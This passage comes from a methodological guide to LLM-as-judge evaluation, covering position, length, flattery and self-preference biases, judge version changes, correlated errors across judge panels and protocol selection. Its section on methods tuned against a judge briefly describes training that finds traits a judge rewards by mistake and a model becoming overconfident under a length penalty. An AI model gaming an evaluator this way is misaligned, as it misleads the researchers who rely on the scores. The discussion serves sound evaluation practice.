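The published bias figures may be too large, however. Suppose there are no ties and a judge's winner changes on a share f of the pairs when the answers swap places. On the remaining pairs, each position wins once. Even if the first position wins both times on every pair that changes, its overall share of wins can't exceed 50% plus f/2. Norman and colleagues report that Qwen 3 8B's verdict changed on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so its bias should be at most about 0.095, half the published value. The published figures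 may be the difference between the two positions' shares, or ties may have affected them. Either way, they are unsuitable for correcting a win rate.

The share of verdicts that change is easier to interpret. It averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder questions of JudgeBench. Between the two benchmarks, it rose from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o mini but fell from just under 4% to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge's record on a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on new prompts. The team switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, and the results could differ with it fully on.

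A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped may reflect position bias or ordinary randomness. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to distinguish the two in extreme cases. If a judge ignores order and picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma 2, one of the older open models in the study, changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so randomness alone can't explain its behaviour. If it had followed position alone, choosing the first answer with probability q, its verdict would have changed with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches the observed rate when q is about 0.88.

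Most judges change their winner on well below 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped, and for these judges the researcher can check for position bias by counting which position they chose both times. Suppose the winner changes on 60 of the 600 pairs in the running example. A judge that was inconsistent but had no position bias would choose whichever answer came first both times on about 30 of those 60, and any count from 22 to 38 would be unremarkable. If the count is 50, the judge favours the first position.

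Judging each pair in both orders removes the average effect of position from the win rate, but it doesn't show which output the judge would otherwise have chosen when position decided the result. If position decides a fifth of the pairs and the judge picks the method's output in 70% of the rest, the win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

### Control the length

Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias was negligible in all 21 judges. They measured it as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was about 0.01, which is less than the sampling error for 2,391 pairs.

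Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) got a much less reassuring result from an experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, flattery, vagueness, jargon or lists. The model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same pairs.

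The judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The judges also chose long and vague answers more often than people did. But people didn't dislike every altered version, and they particularly liked lists. A judge's strong preference for a feature is therefore a bias only if readers don't share it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the assessor, whether a judge or the readers, chooses the altered answer. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the judge disagrees with the majority of the three readers. A judge can have the same skew as the readers and still be miscalibrated, because both might choose the padded answer in 50 of 100 pairs but not in the same 50. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because a majority of three people is itself unreliable. The paper's often-quoted average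 of 39.4% appears to describe four reward models, which score answers during training, not the three chatbots used as judges.

The correlation and the experiment measure different things. Norman and colleagues used the models' original answers, which differed in length, accuracy and much else. The correlation can be close to zero if a judge rewards length on some prompts and penalises it on others, or if the longer answers in a benchmark are often worse and the judge gives them too much credit. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed one feature and kept the rest as similar as they could, so their result is better evidence of what causes a verdict. However, their rewritten answers may be more extreme than anything a real method would produce.

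Two other findings give reason to doubt that length no longer matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Judges that agree with those votes about 85% of the time should show some of the same pattern, so a correlation near zero is surprising. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight more recent judges ranked sets of eight answers to clinical questions. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after adjustment for the model that wrote them. Completeness was one of the criteria, so the longer answers may have earned part of that advantage.

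In the running example, the researchers can start with the 100 pairs that people have read. Suppose, as before, that the method's answer was clearly longer in 70 of them.

| Pairs | Method's wins with people | Method's wins with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Method's answer longer (70) | 46 | 54 |
| Similar length (30) | 12 | 13 |

Eight of the judge's nine extra wins come from pairs in which the method's answer was longer. This suggests the judge gives length more weight than readers do, although the numbers are small. A padding test would give clearer evidence. In this test, a model lengthens 50 baseline answers without adding content, someone checks that it added none, and the judge and a few readers compare the padded and original versions. The same procedure can test for a bias toward flattery if the model adds flattery instead of padding.

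Matching answers on length needs some care because it can overcorrect. RewardBench, a popular set of answer pairs for testing judges, was designed to keep judges from picking the better answer by its length alone. Chen and colleagues found that it overcorrected, so choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time.

### Use a judge from another model family

A judge may favour text from its own model, or from a model by the same company. Counting how often it prefers that text mixes bias with quality. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals. This ranking seems deserved, because the eight judges together also ranked those answers first by a wide margin.

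Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even judges with weak answers did this. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, ranked its own answers above only 30% of their rivals, but still 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

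Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the average effect slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made almost no difference. The physician review was unfinished, so it is not yet clear whether the judges overrate their own answers or the other judges underrate them.

Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to model families, using a panel in which no judge assessed its own text. They calculated how much support each family's answers received in pairwise comparisons from that family's judge and, separately, from the other three judges.

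| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Support from other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

When Awuni and colleagues held the answer fixed and compared judges, Qwen and Yi showed the same bias toward their own families. A more common calculation compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. It made Qwen appear strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi appear unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers in the panel and Yi wrote the worst.

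Familiar style may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also supports this explanation. Ten models chose sets of story constraints from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the models judged the sets blind, self-preference disappeared.

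Some studies find a family preference in only some judges, or in none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human ratings and the average effect of unrelated judges, and found no detectable preference in any of three families. Because the effect varies between judges and tasks, researchers have to measure it in their own study.

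Testing a judge for bias toward its own company's models matters most when the baseline's answers and the new method's answers come from different models. Suppose the baseline is a Llama model and the method has a GPT model revise its drafts. A GPT judge might prefer the method's style, much as OpenAI's grader for GDPval was less accurate on answers from OpenAI's stronger models. To check, the researchers can give 200 of the same pairs to a judge from a company that supplied neither model. That judge may have its own biases, so a small drop in the win rate is only weak evidence that the first judge was biased. A large drop, or a similar drop with several outside judges, is a good reason to distrust the first result.

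### Plant a known defect

A judge can pass the earlier tests without detecting anything important. For example, a judge that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly repeatable and would never favour length or position, but it would miss a wrong deadline in a letter about a parking fine.

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some of their edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". A third group changed only the formatting, word order or tone. Three people decided independently whether each edit had changed the claim, and the researchers used only edits that had the intended effect.

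Seven judges graded the sentences. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cut-off at which each judge's verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of harmless edits, but the judges detected only 31.9% of real changes. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. The judges detected 44.5% of changes that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of deleted hedges.

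These judges were mostly small, cheap models, and each was given one sentence at a time. A stronger judge that compares two full answers side by side might do better. The edits were also subtle, and people may overlook some of them in ordinary reading. Even so, a judge with this weakness could fail to notice when a method makes answers sound more certain than they should.

In the running example, the researchers could test the judge by damaging 50 good answers, each in one way that matters for its prompt. They might change a date in a piece of advice, reverse a finding in a summary, or have a character in a story forget something she learned a page earlier. The judge would then compare each damaged answer with its original in both orders. If two people can easily see the defects but the judge often prefers the damaged answers, the win rates it produces can't support a claim about accuracy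 or coherence.

People also need to check the edits that are meant to be harmless. In one early batch, Chen and colleagues found that readers thought 67% of the padding had changed the claim. The model had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that was not in the original.

### Which errors cancel between method and baseline

A bias affects the comparison only if it treats the two systems differently.

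| Source of error | When it cancels | When it remains |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency | One judge scores both systems with the same instruction | The judge or instruction differs between the systems |
| Position | The judge sees every pair in both orders | The method always appears in the same place |
| Preference for length, flattery or lists | Both systems use them equally | The method changes the style of the answers |
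| Preference for a model family | One model writes both sets of answers | The method brings in another model or trains on its text |
| Failure to notice certain errors | Both systems make them equally often | The method corrects these errors or adds new ones |

Random variation between runs never favours one system on average, but as shown above it pulls a pairwise win rate towards 50%.

Many methods are meant to change how answers read, so biases about style are the least likely to cancel out when a method is compared with its baseline. A program that makes a model revise its drafts will often produce longer and more polished text. If a judge overvalues length and polish, the program will score higher even when the revisions add nothing. A judge can also undervalue a method. One that removes false claims may score little better if the judge failed to detect those claims in the first place.

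### When the judge's version changes

Companies regularly replace their models, and a new version with almost the same name can judge differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, although researchers often assume that newer judges are stricter. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but the difference was unclear on the larger set.

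The upgrade from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much worse. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed. It still wrote specific criticisms of each proposal, so someone reading only its explanations might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the instruction partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code.

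Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality. If the scores bunch together, the researcher should not use the new version. If the order of the items changes more than it does between repeated runs of one version, the researcher needs to judge all the outputs again. If only the average has moved, adjusting the scale may be enough.

Changing the order of the outputs can favour one system, and bunched scores turn real differences into ties. Researchers should record the judge model's exact version and the dates of judging, and use that version throughout. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without telling users, so in a long study it is worth judging the same 50 pairs at the start and end to check for changes.

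### Methods tuned against a judge

If a research team uses a judge to develop a method, that judge's verdict on the finished method is no longer independent evidence. Suppose the team tries ten equally good versions of a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest. In Anand's pairwise experiment, judges' biases towards particular systems had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the judge's biases towards the ten prompts varied that much, the chosen prompt would look about 5 points better than it is. The true figure is probably lower, because versions of one prompt have a lot in common.

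Testing the chosen version on new prompts would correct for luck in the original sample, but not for the judge's bias. Training usually makes this problem worse, because it searches through far more than ten variations and can find traits that the judge rewards by mistake.

Correcting one known bias may only replace it with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to score well with a reward model while penalising long answers. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open trivia questions correctly, while its results on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Confidence and accuracy had not changed when the team trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes.

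Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another. Telling which happened requires outputs from the newly trained model. A team that corrects its judge for length and then uses that judge to tune a method should check the method's final answers for overconfidence and flattery as well as length.

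Light tuning against a judge may do less harm. Zhang and Yang had models revise proposals against a judge for six rounds, with no memory carried between rounds, and found no moderate or large advantage specific to that judge. The test could have missed a small advantage, and it doesn't cover longer training or systems that keep a record of the judge's preferences.

The safest plan is to set aside a judge from another company before development begins and use it only once, on the finished method. If the method wins 70% of comparisons with the judge used during development and 60% with the new one, some of its lead probably depends on the first judge's preferences. A similar win rate from both is more encouraging but not conclusive, because judges from different companies can share a bias. The judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues came from three companies, and as a group they chose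 flattering answers far more often than people did. A method that had learned to flatter could therefore keep its lead with a new judge even if human readers didn't prefer its answers.

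## What several judges add beyond one

Suppose the researchers in the running example give the same 600 pairs to two more model judges, and all three judges favour the method. Model judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs rather than independently, so the second and third verdicts add less evidence than the first.

### Effective votes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. For open-ended output, a judge is "right" when it picks the text that most readers would pick. If each judge has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of three independent judges is right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine 90% of the time. If all nine judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge.

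Real panels fall somewhere in between. Score each judge's error as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. As with several readers' votes on one prompt, this overlap makes the variance of the average 1 + (k − 1)r times what independent judges would give. The number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel is therefore

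effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 provide 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 effective votes. Adding more judges brings the count closer to 1/r, so a panel with this correlation cannot exceed two effective votes.

Suppose two people or models judge the same 100 pairs and each is wrong on 30. Both would be wrong on about 9 pairs if their errors were independent, and on 19 or 20 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

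### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

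The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. Most of the benefit came from the first few judges, as three gave 1.69 effective votes on average and five gave 1.96.

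All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the other items. Unanimity is therefore evidence that a verdict is correct. But the judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

Language inference is a classification task, so these numbers may not carry over to stories or advice. Kohli's closest check to those tasks used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The nine judges supplied 1.99 effective votes, and the panel was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. However, each RewardBench pair has one designated winner, which many open-ended comparisons lack.

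Larger panels have shown the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same kinds of inference task and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how well a panel reproduces the way people's opinions divide on an item, which a count of right and wrong verdicts ignores. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. A panel's value therefore depends on whether the researcher wants correct verdicts or an estimate of how people's opinions divide.

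Both studies had 100 human labels per item. With only one reader per pair, as in the running example, the formula can understate the number of effective votes. Suppose three judges err independently and each matches the majority view of readers on 80% of pairs, while a single reader matches it on 82%, the rate estimated earlier for experts. When the reader disagrees with the majority, every judge who agrees with the majority is counted as wrong. This alone produces an apparent error correlation of about 0.25, and the formula gives two effective votes instead of three.

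### The case for a panel

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models from different companies and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also did slightly better than its best member at ranking chatbots and on two of the three question sets, where kappa rose by only 0.004 and 0.014.

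Kohli's results also support using a panel when a researcher doesn't know which judge is best. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the accuracy a researcher could expect from picking one of them at random. The best judge did as well as the panel, but identifying it required the human labels.

That protection is worth less when human labels are available. On Kohli's other two inference tasks, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate than the best judge. On the main task, dropping any one of six judges from the panel of nine would have made the majority vote more accurate. More elaborate ways to combine votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, helped little. The best reliable method closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges voted independently on one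 task, and less on the others.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample, in which a panel beat each of its members. Seven models with three prompts each, or 21 set-ups, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The comparison somewhat favours the panel, however, because the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the panel's majority matched the label their software had generated. The other 11% of labels went to an expert, and an expert also checked a sample of 400 accepted labels. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in that sample. Unanimity seems to be stronger evidence on a question that the text can settle than on one that divides readers.

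*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, provides the most relevant result for open-ended output. Judges had to predict whether people preferred one answer, the other, or had no preference. The majority vote of eight judges was about as accurate as the best single judge, scoring 47.87% against 48.14% in one test and 50.43% against 50.32% in another. A small model trained on human preferences beat the vote in both tests, with 50.54% and 55.76%. This suggests that human preference data provided some information that adding more untrained judges would not.

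### Another run, another protocol or another model

"Several judges" can mean one model run several times, one model used with several protocols, or several models. Agreement means something different in each case.

| What changes | What agreement makes less likely | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The run | The result came from random variation | Everything built into the model and the protocol |
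| The protocol | The result depends on wording, scale or format | The model's own preferences |
| The model | The result depends on one model's habits | Preferences that most models share |

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, varied all three on the same texts. GPT-4.1 compared answers from two closely matched models on 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the models are level. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts on which the outcome changed between a win, a tie and a loss.

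| Change to the set-up | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | −0.49 points | 26.9% |
| Verdict label only, with no reasoning | −4.09 points | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.18 points | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | −3.97 points | 35.0% |

The rerun changed a fifth of the outcomes but hardly moved the score, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. These changes are acceptable to a researcher who needs only a win rate, but not to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for instance as training data. This 21.2% rate of change is high compared with other measurements of judges at a temperature of zero. Yorke suggests several reasons, including the close match between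 the models and the use of two calls for each outcome.

The label-only format mainly increased ties, from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. It also removed instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole change. Rerunning this set-up changed only 5.6% of outcomes, so it was much more repeatable than the default. Its score was four points lower, but without human labels nobody can tell which score was closer to the truth.

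Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini as the judge left the win rate almost unchanged, even though the outcome changed for more than a third of the pairs. The two judges may have measured the same overall difference, or their different errors may have happened to add up to the same total. With Claude as the judge, the win rate was four points lower, so agreement between the first two judges would have given too much confidence in the exact figure. Yorke ran the Gemini and Claude judges only once each and did not test whether combining judges helps.

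A second study of judge replacement, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), shows how little repeated runs can add. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged misleading pairs of answers. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. This is weak evidence, because the model was right less than half the time and Condorcet's argument gives no reason to expect a gain from such a voter. The correlations between errors on repeated runs are better evidence. They were at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models, so five runs were worth only about 1.0 to 1.4 independent votes.

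The same study tested whether a larger or newer version of a judge is a safe replacement. It made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions in the Qwen3 and MiniMax series, using three datasets of paired answers. Only two comparisons showed a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests, and both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one up. A different judge was the most accurate on each dataset, which is another reason to keep the same judge throughout a study.

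Changing the model usually brings more variety than changing the prompt. In the product-labelling study, three models with one prompt reached 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found that model choice was the largest source of variation when ten recent models rated sentences and marked answers as correct or incorrect. More detailed instructions hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points.

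Judges from different companies can still share errors. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of 0.60 between Claude and Gemini and 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. A panel of the strongest judges from several companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

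Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges on a panel with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd. Some swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made its errors more varied. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so some of the small gain in accuracy may be luck. But membership clearly matters, because Awuni and colleagues found that changing the model families on their panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

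### When every judge has the same bias

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of agreement among model judges that readers didn't share. The study used 60 pairs of short stories, with one story in each pair from a model trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and the other from a model without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair. Five judge set-ups, built from Llama and Qwen models, each scored a different quality, such as empathy or engagement, and the researchers averaged the scores.

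The judges' combined score favoured the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while readers chose it in 55.2% of their votes. Every set-up strongly favoured the reasoning models when run on all five qualities, so replacing the average with a vote among the set-ups would have changed little. The researchers had picked these set-ups because they matched human ratings of older stories fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but that match did not hold for stories by newer models.

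The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% comes partly from how preference is measured. If a judge consistently scores one model slightly higher, that model wins nearly every pair, while differences in taste pull the readers' votes towards 50%. But this can't explain the result for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges preferred R1 in 95% of pairs, while the readers preferred it in 42.9%, with an interval from about 27% to 58%.

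The number of effective votes would not necessarily reveal a problem like this. Suppose readers prefer the method in exactly half of the pairs. Three judges label all of the method's wins correctly, but each independently mislabels a random fifth of the baseline's wins. The correlation between their errors is only 0.11, so the formula gives about 2.5 effective votes. Yet each judge gives the method a win rate of 60%, and averaging the three rates doesn't lower it, because every error favours the method. A majority vote would reduce the figure to about 55% because the judges err on different pairs, but if they all made the same errors, it would stay at 60%.

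Judges may all prefer a particular style. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for combining judges, gives verbosity and formality as examples of hidden factors that affect all of them at once. In the story study, the judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, although sentence length couldn't explain the preference for DeepSeek-R1. A researcher can look for such factors by checking whether all the judges favour the method most on the same kinds of pairs.

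It helps to compare how well judges agree with each other and how well they agree with real outcomes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies show real users two versions of something. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results. Sixteen votes gave only about as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. If three judges of the same stories agree with each other with a kappa of 0.6 but with readers with a kappa of only 0.2, their agreement mostly reflects something readers don't share.

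### Choosing the protocol after seeing the results

Having several judges and protocols also gives a researcher several chances to find a favourable result. Suppose the method has no real advantage and the researcher can choose from six protocols, whose biases towards the method average zero but vary independently, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 600 pairs, a win rate above 54% looks significant. A protocol chosen in advance would pass that threshold by mistake about 14% of the time, mainly because of its own bias. The best of the six would pass it roughly half the time. If the paper reports only that protocol, readers can't tell that it was picked from six.

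Repeating the reported analysis doesn't expose the problem. The researcher chose that model and prompt because they favoured the method, so the same combination will probably favour it again.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often researchers could reach a false conclusion in text annotation by choosing among models and prompts. The study repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a true effect, some combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. These figures describe what a determined researcher could find among many combinations, so the risk from trying three or four protocols is lower. But even the best models led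 to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, so well-meaning researchers also face a risk.

The usual safeguard is to register the analysis before collecting the data, but a researcher can try an existing judge privately and register the protocol afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the full protocol and a list of eligible model families, then using the first eligible model released after registration, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model beforehand.

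They tested the idea on two questions with known answers, using 11 configurations. One question was how many peer reviews from 2020 a machine had written, which should be none. In about 73% of cases, a configuration that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next. They counted a shift of only 3 points as a false effect, so ordinary variation probably explains some of these differences between models. The approach also can't remove a bias that old and new models share. Still, it suits researchers who have spent months testing their method against the current judges.

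### Planning the set-ups for the running example

Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible set-ups in advance, repeating each one and reporting them all. For the running example, three are enough:

- The main judge compares the answers in pairs, in both orders.
- A judge from a company that supplied neither system follows the same protocol.
- The main judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 5.

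Before running the set-ups, the researchers write down which one supplies the main result, the exact model versions and prompts, the number of runs, and the rules for ties. They also need a rule for replies that the program can't read. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points after judges debated their verdicts. But when a judge's first reply was unreadable, the program recorded a vote for answer A. The team had not saved the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

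Suppose the three set-ups give these results, with ties counted as half a win:

| Set-up | Method's win rate | Win rate on a rerun | Pairs with a different outcome from the main set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge, pairwise | 66% | 65% | – |
| Second judge, pairwise | 62% | 62% | 25% |
| Main judge, separate scores | 61% | 60% | 31% |

The researchers can report that the method leads with judges from two companies and under two protocols, with win rates from 61% to 66%. This makes it less likely that the lead depends on one model's biases or on the pairwise format. They should keep 66% as the main result because they specified that set-up in advance, and show the other results beside it. If the separate scores had given 48%, they would have to report that too and say that the lead depends on how the judge is asked.

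Researchers should report each judge set-up's win rate in a separate row. As with human readers, taking a majority vote on each pair would change what the win rate measures and hide how much the set-ups differ. The confidence interval for each set-up should be based on the 600 pairs. Treating three verdicts on each pair as 1,800 independent comparisons would make the interval about 40% narrower without adding any new prompts.

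## Checking the judges against the human sample

The three judge set-ups in the running example gave the method win rates from 61% to 66%. The main judge also assessed the 100 pairs that people have read, so the researchers can compare the verdicts on those pairs to see whether people prefer the same answers.

The comparison is fair only if the researchers drew the 100 pairs at random and never used them to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that even informal tuning, such as looking through the disagreements and rewording the prompt, spoils the check. The judge will then look more accurate on those pairs than it is on the other 500. A team that wants to tune its judge needs a separate set of human verdicts.

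### Where the judge and the readers disagree

| | Judge prefers method | Judge prefers baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer method | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| People prefer baseline | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The judge and the readers agree on 48 + 23 = 71 pairs. Given how often each chose the method, they would agree by chance on 52.7% of pairs (0.58 × 0.67 + 0.42 × 0.33). Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.527) / (1 − 0.527), or about 0.39.

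A third measure is the *squared correlation*. If a win for the method counts as 1 and a win for the baseline as 0, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is

(0.48 − 0.58 × 0.67) / √(0.58 × 0.42 × 0.67 × 0.33) ≈ 0.39

and its square is about 0.155. The judge's verdicts account for only 15.5% of the variation in people's.

Of the 29 pairs where the judge and the readers disagreed, the judge preferred the method in 19 and the readers preferred it in 10. So the judge favoured the method 9 percentage points more often overall than the readers did, which is more than the 8-point margin the researchers are trying to measure. The judge disagreed with the readers on 19 of the 42 pairs (45%) where they preferred the baseline, but on only 10 of the 58 (17%) where they preferred the method.

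The 100 labels are not quite enough to establish that the judge has this 9-point lean. The standard error is √((0.29 − 0.09²)/100), or 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 19 points. The judge may have no lean, or one twice as large as the method's apparent advantage. If the true lean is 9 points and the judge and humans still disagree on 29% of pairs, a study needs about 370 labelled pairs for a 90% chance of detecting it.

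### What the summary figures leave out

Agreement, kappa and squared correlation depend very little on which system a judge's errors favour. Suppose a second judge also disagrees with the readers on 29 pairs, but favours the method in 15 of them and the baseline in 14.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 71% | 71% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Squared correlation | 0.155 | 0.162 |
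| Lean towards the method | 9 points | 1 point |

The method's win rate on these pairs is 58% according to the readers, 59% according to the second judge, and 67% according to the first. If a paper reported only kappa, the two judges would look interchangeable. Researchers should report all four counts so that anyone can calculate how far each judge's win rate is from the readers'.

A high agreement rate is also weaker evidence for a judge when one system wins most of the time. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 5,360 comparisons between a 2023 version of GPT-4 and other models. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human votes 72.05% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. People had chosen that version of GPT-4 in about 76% of the comparisons, so always picking it would have matched their votes more often than GPT-5.2 did.

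Researchers can detect a judge like that using kappa and the squared correlation. The squared correlation also determines how much the judge can add to the human labels when researchers combine the two. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below about 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the running example is below both thresholds at 0.155, although with 100 pairs the true value could plausibly range from about 0.05 to 0.30.

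### Comparing the judge with another reader

Whether 71% agreement between the judge and a human reader is good depends on how often two readers agree with each other. If they agree on only 72% of pairs, the judge agrees with a reader about as often as another reader would.

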